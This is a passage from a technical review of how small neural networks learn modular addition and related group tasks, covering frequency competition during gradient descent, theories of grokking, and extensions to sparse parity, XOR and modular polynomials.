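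These results measure different things. He, Wang and colleagues counted neurons in a wide squaring network, and their approximate loss is a sum of separate terms, one per neuron, so no neuron affects another. Chughtai and colleagues counted the runs in which a representation contributed to the logits of a ReLU network with 128 neurons. Neurons in such a network affect one another, because once some have reduced the loss, there is less left for the others to reduce. The size of the ρ-set may then matter more than the starting weights, since a representation that needs many neurons is at a disadvantage when there are few.

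That would explain why some representations are more common than others across many runs, but it doesn't predict which ones will appear in a particular run. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this might be predictable from the initial weights. Nobody has shown this for general groups, and He, Wang and colleagues list even the final distribution of neurons over the larger representations as an open problem.

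## What analyses of gradient descent explain

The margin theorems describe finished networks, but they don't establish whether or how training reaches such a network. They also don't determine which frequency a given neuron has, because in a wide network with the largest margin it could have any of them. After training, a neuron has a single frequency, although its initial weights were random and contained some of every frequency.

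To explain where that one frequency came from, researchers have to follow the weights during training. Most focus on early training, when the weights are small and the equations are much simpler.

### Small weights keep neurons and frequencies apart

If all the weights are small, the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives every answer a probability near 1/p (4.3% for p = 23). Neurons influence each other's training only through these probabilities. As long as the probabilities stay near 1/p, each neuron changes as if it were the only one in the network.

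As He and colleagues show, the cross-entropy loss then reduces, apart from a constant, to minus the total lead of the correct logit over the average logit. Morwani and colleagues maximized nearly the same quantity when they looked for the best single neuron, so their formula applies here too. It has one term per frequency, proportional to the product of the neuron's wave heights at that frequency. No term mixes two frequencies, so a neuron's wave at frequency 3 grows or shrinks independently of its wave at frequency 5.

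Training thus begins as many separate small problems, one for each pair of neuron and frequency. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, there are 5,632 problems.

### Why one frequency takes over

Take a neuron with two input lists and an output list, and suppose that at some frequency its three waves have the same height x and aligned phases. The term for that frequency is proportional to x³, and gradient descent changes each height at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. With a weight decay of λ, the equations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reduce to

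$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x,$$

where C is a positive constant that is the same for every frequency.

Without weight decay, a wave that starts at height x₀ has height x₀/(1 − Cx₀t) at time t. Its height becomes infinite at t = 1/(Cx₀), which is 50/C for a wave that starts at 0.02 and 100/C for one that starts at 0.01. At time 49/C, the first wave has reached a height of 1 and the second is still below 0.02, so the ratio of their heights has grown from 2 to about 50. If each wave grew in proportion to its height, the ratio would have stayed at 2.

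No real weight becomes infinite, of course. Well before the blow-up, the logits are no longer small and the approximation fails.

Weight decay adds a threshold. Below a height of λ/C, the decay term is larger than the growth term and the wave dies out.

| Weight decay (with C = 1) | Threshold | Blow-up time from 0.02 | Blow-up time from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 57.5 | 138.6 |
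| 0.015 | 0.015 | 92.4 | dies out |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | dies out | dies out |

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* includes a more general version for waves of unequal height. A frequency survives only if it would have blown up before time 1/λ without weight decay. Decay delays the surviving frequencies but doesn't change their order, so the same frequency blows up first with or without it.

The paper's experiments trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on 80% of the addition table for modulus 113, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. With no weight decay (λ = 0), the networks fitted every training example, including the wrong labels, and got none of the held-out examples right. At λ = 0.0001 they fitted nearly everything and also generalized. At 0.0005 they generalized and stopped fitting the wrong labels, and at 0.001 they failed to learn. Most neurons shrank toward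 zero while a few grew, with their weights concentrated at one frequency, which fits the threshold well.

But networks don't need weight decay to learn waves. When He and colleagues trained networks on the full table without weight decay, each neuron still ended up with one frequency. The quadratic growth is enough to separate the frequencies when no examples are missing.

### Adding the phases

Random waves don't start out aligned. In the network that He and colleagues analyze, a and b share one input list. At a given frequency, let that list have height α and phase φ, and let the output list have height β and phase ψ. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ, which is zero in a trained neuron. For neurons that square their input, the early dynamics are approximately

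$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$
$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-p\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

(The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its appendix has a plus, which is what the equations for the two separate phases give.)

The waves' growth depends on cos D, and the rotation of their phases depends on sin D. If D is below 90 degrees, both waves grow while their phases turn toward alignment. If D is above 90 degrees, cos D is negative and both waves shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring D below 90 degrees. At exactly 180 degrees, sin D is zero and the phases don't turn, but the slightest disturbance starts them turning.

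The three equations imply that α²β sin D stays constant, so D must shrink as the waves grow. If α and β start equal and D starts at 90 degrees, D falls to 5 degrees by the time the output wave reaches 1.9 times its original height. Most of the alignment therefore happens while the weights are still small, which is also when the equations are accurate.

Solving the equations for equal starting heights shows how much a bad starting phase costs.

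| Starting misalignment | 0° | 30° | 90° | 150° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to blow-up, relative to 0° | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.97 | 3.02 |

The first 30 degrees of phase hardly matter. Blow-up time is inversely proportional to starting height, so a wave that starts at 90 degrees can offset the delay by starting 21% taller. Heights vary a good deal across frequencies in a random start, so both height and phase affect which frequency dominates.

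### What has been proved about the competition

He et al. call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency in a neuron starts with a random height and misalignment. Their results rely on different assumptions about the starting weights.

| Result | Starting weights | Activation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron keeps its one frequency | One frequency per neuron, equal small heights | Squaring | Proved for the early stage |
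| Phases align | One frequency per neuron, equal small heights | Squaring | Proved for the idealized equations |
| The frequency with the smallest misalignment wins | All frequencies, equal small heights | Squaring | Proved, with high probability |
| Taller and better-aligned waves tend to win | Fully random | Squaring | Observed |
| A neuron roughly keeps its one frequency | One frequency per neuron | ReLU | Observed, with a partial proof |

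The theorem in the first row shows that a single-frequency neuron stays that way, but not how it came to have only one frequency. The explanation for that depends on the initialization in the third row, where every frequency in a neuron starts with the same amplitude and only the phases differ.

When the heights are equal, the race between frequencies is very close. With 11 frequencies and random phases, the smallest misalignment averages 15 degrees and the next smallest 30 degrees, and the corresponding blow-up times differ by about 1.5%. In the idealized equations, the winner's output wave must grow roughly 500-fold before it is ten times as tall as the runner-up's. The weights must therefore start extremely small for the race to finish before the approximation fails, and the proof assumes a very small starting scale.

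Each neuron can end up with a single frequency even if the starting heights are unequal. The theorem for general groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* covers random starts, but it doesn't identify which frequency a neuron ends up with.

The analysis also explains why the phases are evenly spread, as the network's majority voting requires. The equations contain the phases only through D, so no input phase has an advantage over another. He and colleagues prove, again for the idealized equations, that with infinitely many neurons, phases that start evenly spread stay that way while they align. In a network of 128 neurons with hand-set weights for p = 23, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the input phases covered the whole circle, but 4.82, which is worse than uniform guessing, when they covered only a fifth of it.

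A squared activation simplifies the mathematics, but He et al. report that networks using it often train unstably, because the feedback that favors one frequency within a neuron also favors some neurons over others. A few neurons that start well aligned grow so fast that they dominate the output, and the rest never grow enough, a problem that ReLU networks don't have.

The growth law doesn't carry over to ReLU. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron only doubles the gradient, so larger neurons don't grow disproportionately faster. ReLU also mixes the frequencies within a neuron, so they no longer evolve separately. He and colleagues instead started ReLU neurons with one frequency each. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that started with frequency 1 had picked up small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input list and of frequencies 2 and 3 in its output list. They prove that for large p,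 the push toward the r-th multiple of a neuron's frequency is smaller than the push toward the frequency itself by a factor of about r². They also prove that once the phases are aligned, the gradient makes the main wave taller without shifting it.

A square wave consists of its main frequency plus odd multiples of it, like those in the input list. This leakage could therefore be an early stage of the square waves that Swaroop found in ReLU networks, although neither paper tests the connection. He and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron roughly preserves a frequency it already has, which is a much weaker result than proving which frequency it will learn from a random start.

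### Deriving the waves from the table

All of these calculations begin by writing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects to this step and starts its own derivation from statistics of the training examples.

The relevant statistic is the probability of each combination of second input and answer, given the first input. In the full addition table, if the first input is *a*, the only answer to each *b* is *a* + *b* mod *p*. The matrix of these probabilities is 1/*p* times a shift matrix, which moves every entry of a list by *a* places. For *p* = 5, a shift by one turns the list (w₀, w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) into (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄, w₀).

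For small weights and separate input lists u and v, the gradient depends on the data mainly through these matrices. Up to a constant factor in the first term, one entry of u changes according to

$$\frac{du[a]}{dt}=\frac1p\sum_{b}v[b]\,w[a+b]-\bar v\,\bar w-\lambda\,u[a],$$

where the bars denote averages over the list. The sum compares v with a copy of w that has been shifted by a places.

The shifts commute, meaning they can be applied in any order, since a shift by 2 and a shift by 3 make a shift by 5 whichever comes first. Commuting matrices of this kind share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each matrix only multiplies by a number. If a shift by one place multiplies a list by ω, the list must be proportional to 1, ω, ω², and so on. Shifting by p places returns the list to where it started, so ωᵖ = 1. The solutions are p complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle, and the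 real and imaginary parts of the resulting lists are cosine and sine waves with a whole number of cycles.

In this basis, the equations separate into one small system per frequency, with three variables for the waves in u, v and w. These are essentially the equations He and colleagues use, adapted to two input lists.

As with the margin theorem, the objection doesn't undermine the proofs, since He and colleagues derive the separation of frequencies instead of assuming it. But they had to know which basis to try. The shift matrices identify that basis from the data alone. No other basis is possible, because the p values of ω are all different, which makes the eigenvectors unique up to scale. The same method can be used for tasks where nobody knows the right basis in advance, and the paper tests it on bitwise XOR.

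The derivation needs an activation function with curvature at zero, since the useful term comes from the second derivative. Squaring and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, have this curvature, but tanh and linear functions don't. In the experiments, networks with tanh generalized poorly and linear networks could hardly fit the training set, while squaring and ReLU worked with a suitable weight decay. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the theory neither explains nor rules out its success.

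The analysis can handle missing examples and wrong labels. If a share α of the training labels is random, the main term of the gradient is multiplied by 1 − α on average. The remaining error averages zero, and its variance falls with the cube of the modulus. In the experiments, the simplified gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher.

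The same statistics explain why, in the first epochs, the loss falls faster on examples with random labels than on correct ones. Two examples can reinforce each other when they share an input and a label. Two correct examples never share both, because no answer occurs twice in any row or column of the addition table. With 10% random labels and the full table, a randomly labeled example shares an input and a label with about two other examples on average, and a correct one with about 0.2. This is good evidence for the method, because the prediction doesn't rely on knowing that the network will learn waves.

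### Learning one frequency after another

So far, neurons have not affected one another, but they start to interact once their outputs are no longer close to zero. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) includes this interaction. It starts from the observation that when networks are trained from very small weights, the loss often stays level for a long time, drops suddenly, and then levels off again.

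Some analyses of gradient descent divide the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps.

1. Each dormant neuron adjusts its weights to maximize its utility, which measures how well its output correlates with the part of the target that the active neurons still get wrong. The direction of its weights changes much faster than their size. The loss stays level until one neuron has accumulated enough utility to become active.
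2. The active neurons jointly minimize the loss, which drops. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues use squaring neurons and train on the full table with mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. They build the inputs from a template, which can be any list of p numbers with average zero. They represent the number a by the template shifted by a places, and the network has to output the template shifted by a + b places. One-hot lists, with their average subtracted, are a special case.

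They prove that the dormant neuron with the highest utility consists of three waves at the template's strongest frequency, with aligned phases, and that the utility has no other local maximum. The highest utility is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength. For the one-hot template and a neuron whose weights have total length 1, it comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{p^{3/2}}.$$

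This is (p − 1)/p times the largest margin in Theorem 7. The small difference arises because the utility compares the correct logit with the average of all logits, while the margin proof compares it with the average of the wrong ones. The same neuron maximizes both quantities, so the early stage of training and margin maximization favor exactly the same kind of neuron.

Once a group of at least six neurons has fitted a frequency, that frequency disappears from the utility of the dormant neurons, and the next strongest frequency takes its place. The network therefore learns the template's frequencies in decreasing order of strength.

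Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20 and 18 neurons, using a template made of three cosine waves.

| Frequency in the template | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Highest utility, relative to frequency 5 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| Predicted drop in the loss | 5.00 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. The neurons divided into groups by frequency, with their phases spread out within each group. A numerical simulation of the two alternating steps, started from the same weights, closely matched the real training run. The formula for when each drop occurs gives only the earliest possible time.

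The theory predicts an order, but not for ordinary modular addition. A one-hot template contains every frequency at the same strength, so the frequencies tie and the outcome again depends on the starting weights. The theory is also less complete than the experiment might suggest. Kunin and colleagues prove that their two-step procedure matches gradient flow for a much simpler kind of linear network, but not for this network, and their analysis of the second step assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

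Their account does add a reason for a network to cover all the frequencies. In the model of He and colleagues, coverage depends on chance, and with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 47 neurons on average. When the interaction is included, dormant neurons can gain only from frequencies the network hasn't yet learned.

Yuandong Tian worked on the same problem earlier. According to He and colleagues, his *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) analyzes a modified squared loss in terms of waves and extends the analysis to other commutative structures. It also gives, they say, a heuristic derivation of how frequencies evolve in a network with infinitely many neurons. A second paper by Tian, from 2025, divides training into three stages. The network first learns without forming features, then forms features independently,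 and finally the features interact. The equations for small weights describe something like the second stage, and the interaction between active and dormant neurons resembles the third.

### Predicting a particular run

In a plain-language account of their work, He and colleagues write that the final predictor is "entirely determined by the random initialization". If every training step uses all the examples, the initialization is the only random part of training, so this would be true of almost any network. A prediction based on the initialization is useful only if it is simpler than training the network and seeing what happens.

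The rule predicts which of a neuron's frequencies will blow up first by comparing their starting amplitudes and misalignments. The proof covers only equal starting amplitudes. In the experiments from random starts, neurons tend to follow the rule but are not guaranteed to.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* tested the simplified equations directly. It trained a GELU network with 50 neurons on the full table for modulus 7 and ran the equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations gave the right frequency for 93% of these roughly 25 neurons. Modulus 7 has only three frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The result is clearly better than chance, but the test is small, and predicting the dominant frequency among 56 would be much harder.

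The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 512 neurons and 56 available frequencies. If each neuron learned its frequency independently and all frequencies were equally likely, the chance that any particular frequency would be missing is about 1 in 10,000. In that network 51 of the 56 were missing, so something must have coordinated the neurons.

The most obvious candidate is the learned embedding, because all the neurons read their inputs through it. If a few frequencies became slightly stronger in the embedding early in training, gradient descent would push every neuron toward them, much as it pushes neurons toward the strongest frequencies in a fixed template. The analyses of modular addition by He and colleagues and Kunin and colleagues hold the input representation fixed, so they can't show how this shared bias would arise, or why it would favor the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues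 found.

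## Whether the theories account for the delay before generalization

Most of the analyses of gradient descent described so far cover training on the whole table, so they can't explain why generalization is delayed. Because test accuracy stays low for most of the delay, researchers have to measure the network's internal computation to find out what is changing.

### Watching the circuit form

For each candidate answer, the logits form a table with one entry per pair (a, b). Nanda and colleagues rewrote these tables as sums of products of waves in a and waves in b. A network that ran only the Fourier algorithm would need 21 of the 12,769 possible terms, one constant, plus four products for each of the five key frequencies.

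Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every term except the key frequencies, so it measures how well the circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over many terms, so deleting the few key frequencies should raise this loss only slightly if the network has memorized the pairs, but a lot if it relies on the circuit.

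Together, the two measures divided the transformer's training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

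The circuit was therefore in place well before the network generalized. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the lag to interference from the memorized answers, which add noise to the logits of unseen pairs and hide the circuit's output until the circuit is strong enough to outweigh the noise.

A rough calculation shows how gradual changes can produce a sudden jump. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer's logit a fixed lead over those of the 112 wrong answers, and memorization adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit.

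| Lead from the circuit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 1% | 8% | 31% | 66% | 91% | 99% |

Accuracy depends only on the ratio of lead to noise. If the lead stays at 2 and the noise halves, accuracy rises from 31% to 91% with no change in the circuit. Removing the memorized answers can therefore be enough to cause the jump.

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both later phases. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does. With less weight decay, their networks took much longer to generalize, and without regularization they never did.

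### Different stages in a smaller network

He et al. also divide grokking into three stages, but different ones. They trained their two-layer ReLU network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2.

The first stage was memorization. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. By step 2,200, it had memorized all the training pairs, and test accuracy was about 70%.

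That 70% comes from the architecture, not from partial generalization. The network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so it always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. With this split, about 72% of the held-out pairs should appear in the training set in reverse order, and the network failed completely on the rest.

In the second stage, the strongest wave in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, the gradient of the loss was so small that weight decay dominated, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

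The two accounts describe memorization differently. In the transformer, the key frequencies were still unused when memorization ended, and the circuit then grew alongside the memorized answers. In the smaller network, many neurons already had a leading frequency by step 2,200. He et al. call the memorizing network a perturbed Fourier solution, which generalized once the perturbations were gone.

The order of events differs too. The transformer's test loss dropped only after the circuit had formed, whereas the smaller network's test loss dropped while its neurons were still losing their extra frequencies. The transformer's weights shrank during the delay before generalization, but the smaller network's weights kept growing until about step 10,000.

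The share of the table used for training may explain much of this. With 75% of the pairs, the gradient should resemble the full-table gradient, which leads directly to waves, whereas with 30% it depends more on which pairs are in the training set. But the architecture and the modulus also differ, so this is only a guess.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Neither set of stages explains why memorization comes first. The leading explanation is that training starts in a regime where the network's features barely change and only later enters one where it learns new features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from the approximation

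$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where w₀ is the list of starting weights and the gradient ∇f measures how much the output responds to each weight. While the approximation holds, the gradients act as a fixed set of features, and training only decides how much of each to use.

A network is in the lazy regime, or kernel regime, when the gradients of its output with respect to its weights barely change during training. It then behaves like a kernel method. Apart from its starting output, its answer to a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. The random starting weights determine the similarity measure, which is called the neural tangent kernel. In the rich regime the gradients change, which they must do for the network to learn waves.

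Multiplying a network's output by a large factor α lets tiny changes in the weights alter the output greatly, so the network can fit its training examples before its features have changed much. This is called lazy training. Large initial weights and very wide layers have a similar effect.

Kumar and colleagues expect grokking when the network starts out lazy, its initial kernel is poorly suited to the task, and the training set is large enough for feature learning but too small for the initial kernel. Their main example is a quadratic function of D inputs. A kernel method needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, so a lazy network trained on 1,000 examples should fit them first and generalize later.

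The best evidence for this theory comes from interventions. When Kumar and colleagues changed only α in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, the delay shrank continuously until it vanished. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) does the same with the size of the starting weights. It counts a run as grokking if the network takes more than twice as long to generalize as to fit the training set. For modular addition, grokking set in when the starting weights were about 0.4 times their usual size. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialization.

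There are also proofs, but for simpler tasks. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs with large starting weights and a small weight decay in several settings, including sparse linear prediction and matrix completion (filling in a matrix's missing entries). Training first approaches the kernel solution, which overfits, and weight decay later moves the weights to a solution that generalizes. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes this later move as a slow drift through weights that fit the training data, toward those with a smaller norm.

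### How many examples addition needs

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to modular addition. It uses a two-layer squaring network with separate input weights for a and b, the same architecture as in the margin theorem.

The result for the early regime relies on a symmetry. Suppose we rename the numbers at random, with separate renamings for a, for b and for the answers. With one-hot inputs, the renamed table is exactly as hard to learn as the original, both for a network with random starting weights and for its initial kernel. A kernel fixed in advance would therefore have to work for all the renamed tables at once, and a weighted sum of n similarities can't do that unless n is a sizable share of the table's entries.

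More precisely, they prove that, for some constant C, any kernel method with this symmetry trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. They also prove that, in a version of the task with a single numerical output, the kernel of a moderately wide network can fit the training data perfectly. One would therefore expect a lazy network to memorize the training data on this task without generalizing.

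This result doesn't rule out high accuracy, because it concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for accuracy but don't prove it. The theorem also gives no value for C, so the grokking experiments above, which used 30% and 75% of the table, might have used more than Cp² entries.

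For the later regime they prove that far fewer examples are enough. The theorem covers networks that fit their training pairs and have a normalized margin within a constant factor of the largest possible, where normalizing means dividing by the cube of the largest absolute weight. If the width is at least 8p and grows only in proportion to p, the share of pairs such a network gets wrong is at most about

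$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed therefore grows like p^(5/3), whereas the trivial bound is p², the whole table. In an earlier abstract, Mohamadi and colleagues describe this as the first bound for modular addition that beats the trivial one, to the best of their knowledge.

| Modulus p | p^(5/3) | p² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
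| 23 | 186 | 529 | 35% |
| 113 | 2,641 | 12,769 | 21% |
| 613 | 44,235 | 375,769 | 12% |

These ratios show how the requirement scales, but they aren't thresholds for real networks. Even if every hidden constant were 1, guaranteeing an error below 10% would take 100 × p^(5/3) examples, which is more than the whole table contains for any p below a million.

To show that a large margin is possible, Mohamadi and colleagues build a network out of sines and cosines, based partly on the circuit that Nanda and colleagues had found. But their bound holds for any network with a large enough margin, whether or not it uses sines and cosines, so the bound doesn't explain why the circuit forms.

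Mohamadi and colleagues trained on between 2p^(3/2) and 2p^(5/3) pairs for six moduli p from 113 to 613, and they report support for the p^(5/3) scaling. This range of moduli is too narrow to test the scaling precisely, because p^(5/3) grows only 1.3 times as much as p^(3/2) between the smallest modulus and the largest.

They also measured the kernel during training. In both the two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, it hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then it changed drastically. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but the network took longer to generalize.

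This fits the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which did not use the key frequencies while it memorized. If the theory is right, that transformer's kernel should start to change near epoch 1,400, when the circuit begins to form, rather than near epoch 9,400, when test loss drops. The network of He and colleagues fits less well, since its neurons were already concentrating on single frequencies while it memorized. It may have left the lazy regime before it finished fitting the data, and measuring its kernel would check this directly.

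### Grokking without weight decay or gradient descent

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks needed regularization to grok, but other networks have grokked without it. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay in their division run. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, and it generalized late while the norm of its weights increased, so a falling norm can't be the general cause of grokking. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large starting weights had seemed important in earlier work because such weights make a network lazy.

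In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why unregularized networks often fail to generalize at all. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 still gives 1. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 20, the computed loss on that example rounds to zero, and the example has almost no further effect on the weights. An unregularized network can therefore stop learning soon after it memorizes the training set. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

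They tested the explanation by preventing the collapse. Higher numerical precision helped for a while, and so did replacing softmax with a version less prone to rounding errors. With the new softmax, networks grokked on the standard tasks without any regularization, and their weight norm didn't fall rapidly as they generalized. In some earlier experiments, weight decay may therefore have helped partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. Without weight decay, though, the transition tends to come much later and less sharply, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization unclear.

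Grokking doesn't require gradient descent. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) observed it on modular arithmetic in kernel machines that learn features without backpropagation and have no layers of weights to decay. The training procedure fits the machine to the data and computes how strongly its output responds to each direction in the input, averaged over the training examples. It then adjusts the kernel to emphasize the directions with the strongest response, and repeats.

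This doesn't contradict the theorem about kernels, which covers only kernels chosen before the data are seen. It supports the theory's central claim, that generalization can't happen until the features change. But it means that the equations for competing frequencies can't completely explain grokking, because they describe gradient descent.

### Predicting the step

None of these theories gives the step at which test accuracy rises in modular addition, but they predict the direction of several effects. A larger α or larger starting weights lengthen the delay, and enough data removes it.

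The speed of weight decay does not by itself predict the delay. In the transformer, weight decay removed 0.1% of each weight per step, so a weight subject to nothing else would halve about every 690 steps. In the smaller network, with the settings that He and colleagues report, it would halve about every 3,500 steps. The time from the end of memorization to the end of the sharp fall in test loss was about 18 halvings in the transformer and about two in the smaller network. Any formula for the delay would also have to include how strongly the training data hold the memorized answers in place.

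In modular addition, restricted loss gives no advance warning, because the key frequencies differ from run to run and researchers learn them only from the finished network. Some tasks don't have this problem. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies both measures to a parity task where the correct rule is a fixed checkerboard pattern, which is known before training starts.

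Researchers can compute other measures during training, such as the change in the network's kernel or how concentrated each neuron's spectrum is. These can show that features are forming, but no one has established a level at which test accuracy must rise. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they also lack a general notion of a critical point that would let them predict the transition.

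## Small networks on tasks without group structure

The theorems about learned features cover one kind of task, combining two elements of a finite group. Researchers have also trained equally small networks on parities, polynomials, brackets and random sequences. Some of these tasks turn out to have group structure, and the theory mostly still applies to those.

### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the input is a list of n signs, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. With n = 10 and k = 4, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 210 possible sets of four signs.

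Morwani and colleagues analyze this task with the margin method they used for modular addition. Their network raises a weighted sum of the inputs to the power k:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(u_i\cdot x)^k\,w_i.$$

Here u has one weight for each input sign, and w has two entries, one for each possible answer. The norm is again L₂,ₖ₊₁. Their Theorem 8 covers networks with at least 2^(k−1) neurons, for which the largest normalized margin is

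$$\gamma^*=k!\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{(k+1)^{k+1}}},$$

or about 0.61 for k = 4. In every network that reaches this margin, the active neurons put no weight on the irrelevant inputs. A neuron's weights on the k relevant inputs all have the same absolute value, which equals the length of w, and the two entries of w are equal and opposite. If the product of the k weights is positive, the neuron supports the answer 1, and otherwise it supports −1.

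Multiplying out the power gives many products of input signs, but only the product of the k relevant signs is correlated with the answer over all inputs. Its coefficient is k! times the product of the neuron's k relevant weights, so a weight on an irrelevant input uses up part of the norm budget without increasing that coefficient. For a fixed sum of squares, the product of the k relevant weights and the length of w is largest when all k + 1 values are equal.

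For k = 2, two neurons are enough, by the difference-of-squares trick from modular addition. For k = 4, the network needs eight neurons, one for each pair of opposite sign patterns, because opposite patterns give the same fourth power.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons on the task with n = 10 and k = 4, using 30,000 steps of gradient descent and a small L₂,₅ penalty. The margin approached the predicted value, and the neurons with the largest norm had the predicted weights. (An appendix calls this network quadratic, which must be a slip, because the square of a sum contains products of only two inputs.) The match is more complete than for modular addition in one respect, because there is only one set of relevant inputs and so no frequencies that could vary between runs.

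But parity is still an algebraic task. Lists of n signs form a group under entrywise multiplication. If we multiply two lists, the parity of the result is the product of their parities, so parity is a one-dimensional representation of this group and therefore its own character. The network has to compute only this one character. The input encoding also helps because it gives the network one weight per sign, whereas one-hot inputs hide the group's structure.

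### XOR

The XOR of two numbers, written in binary, has a 1 in each position where their bits differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* applies its method to the XOR table for the numbers 0 to 63. For each first input a, the training data give a matrix that moves entry b of a list to position a XOR b. These matrices correspond to the shift matrices in modular addition. Each has no eigenvalues other than 1 and −1, so it allows many different bases of eigenvectors, but all 64 matrices share only one basis, up to scale. For two-bit numbers, the shared eigenvectors are as follows.

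| Bits that determine the sign | 0 (00) | 1 (01) | 2 (10) | 3 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| First | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each row is the parity of some of the number's bits, so the features predicted for XOR are the functions a network must compute in the parity task. Together, the rows form the Hadamard basis. The paper predicted that a neuron's weights would concentrate on one row. By epoch 200, many neurons had a single dominant row, the same one in both inputs and the output, and the neurons most concentrated on one row tended to have the largest norms.

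XOR is a group operation, and Theorem 9 of Morwani and colleagues already covers it, although the paper presents its XOR result as an extension to a new operation. The paper did derive the basis from the data alone. The theorem applies because all of the group's characters are real and the sum in the theorem's condition is −1 for every element except the identity. For a squaring network with at least 126 neurons, it makes the same prediction about single neurons and also predicts that all 63 nontrivial lists should appear.

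The method of *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a basis only if the matrices computed from the data share their eigenvectors. They always do for a commutative group, but there's no reason to expect this for an arbitrary table.

### Modular polynomials

Polynomials are a natural next step after addition because they use the same numbers and modulus. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many formulas modulo 97, with three random seeds each and up to 300,000 steps. They started with 30% of the table and recorded how much of it the networks needed to generalize.

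The middle column below is a rewriting of each formula and doesn't come from the paper.

| Formula | As a single group operation | Share of the table needed |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)³ | addition, with the sum then cubed | 30% |
| a² − b² | subtraction of squares | 30% |
| ab + a + b | multiplication: (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 | 30% |
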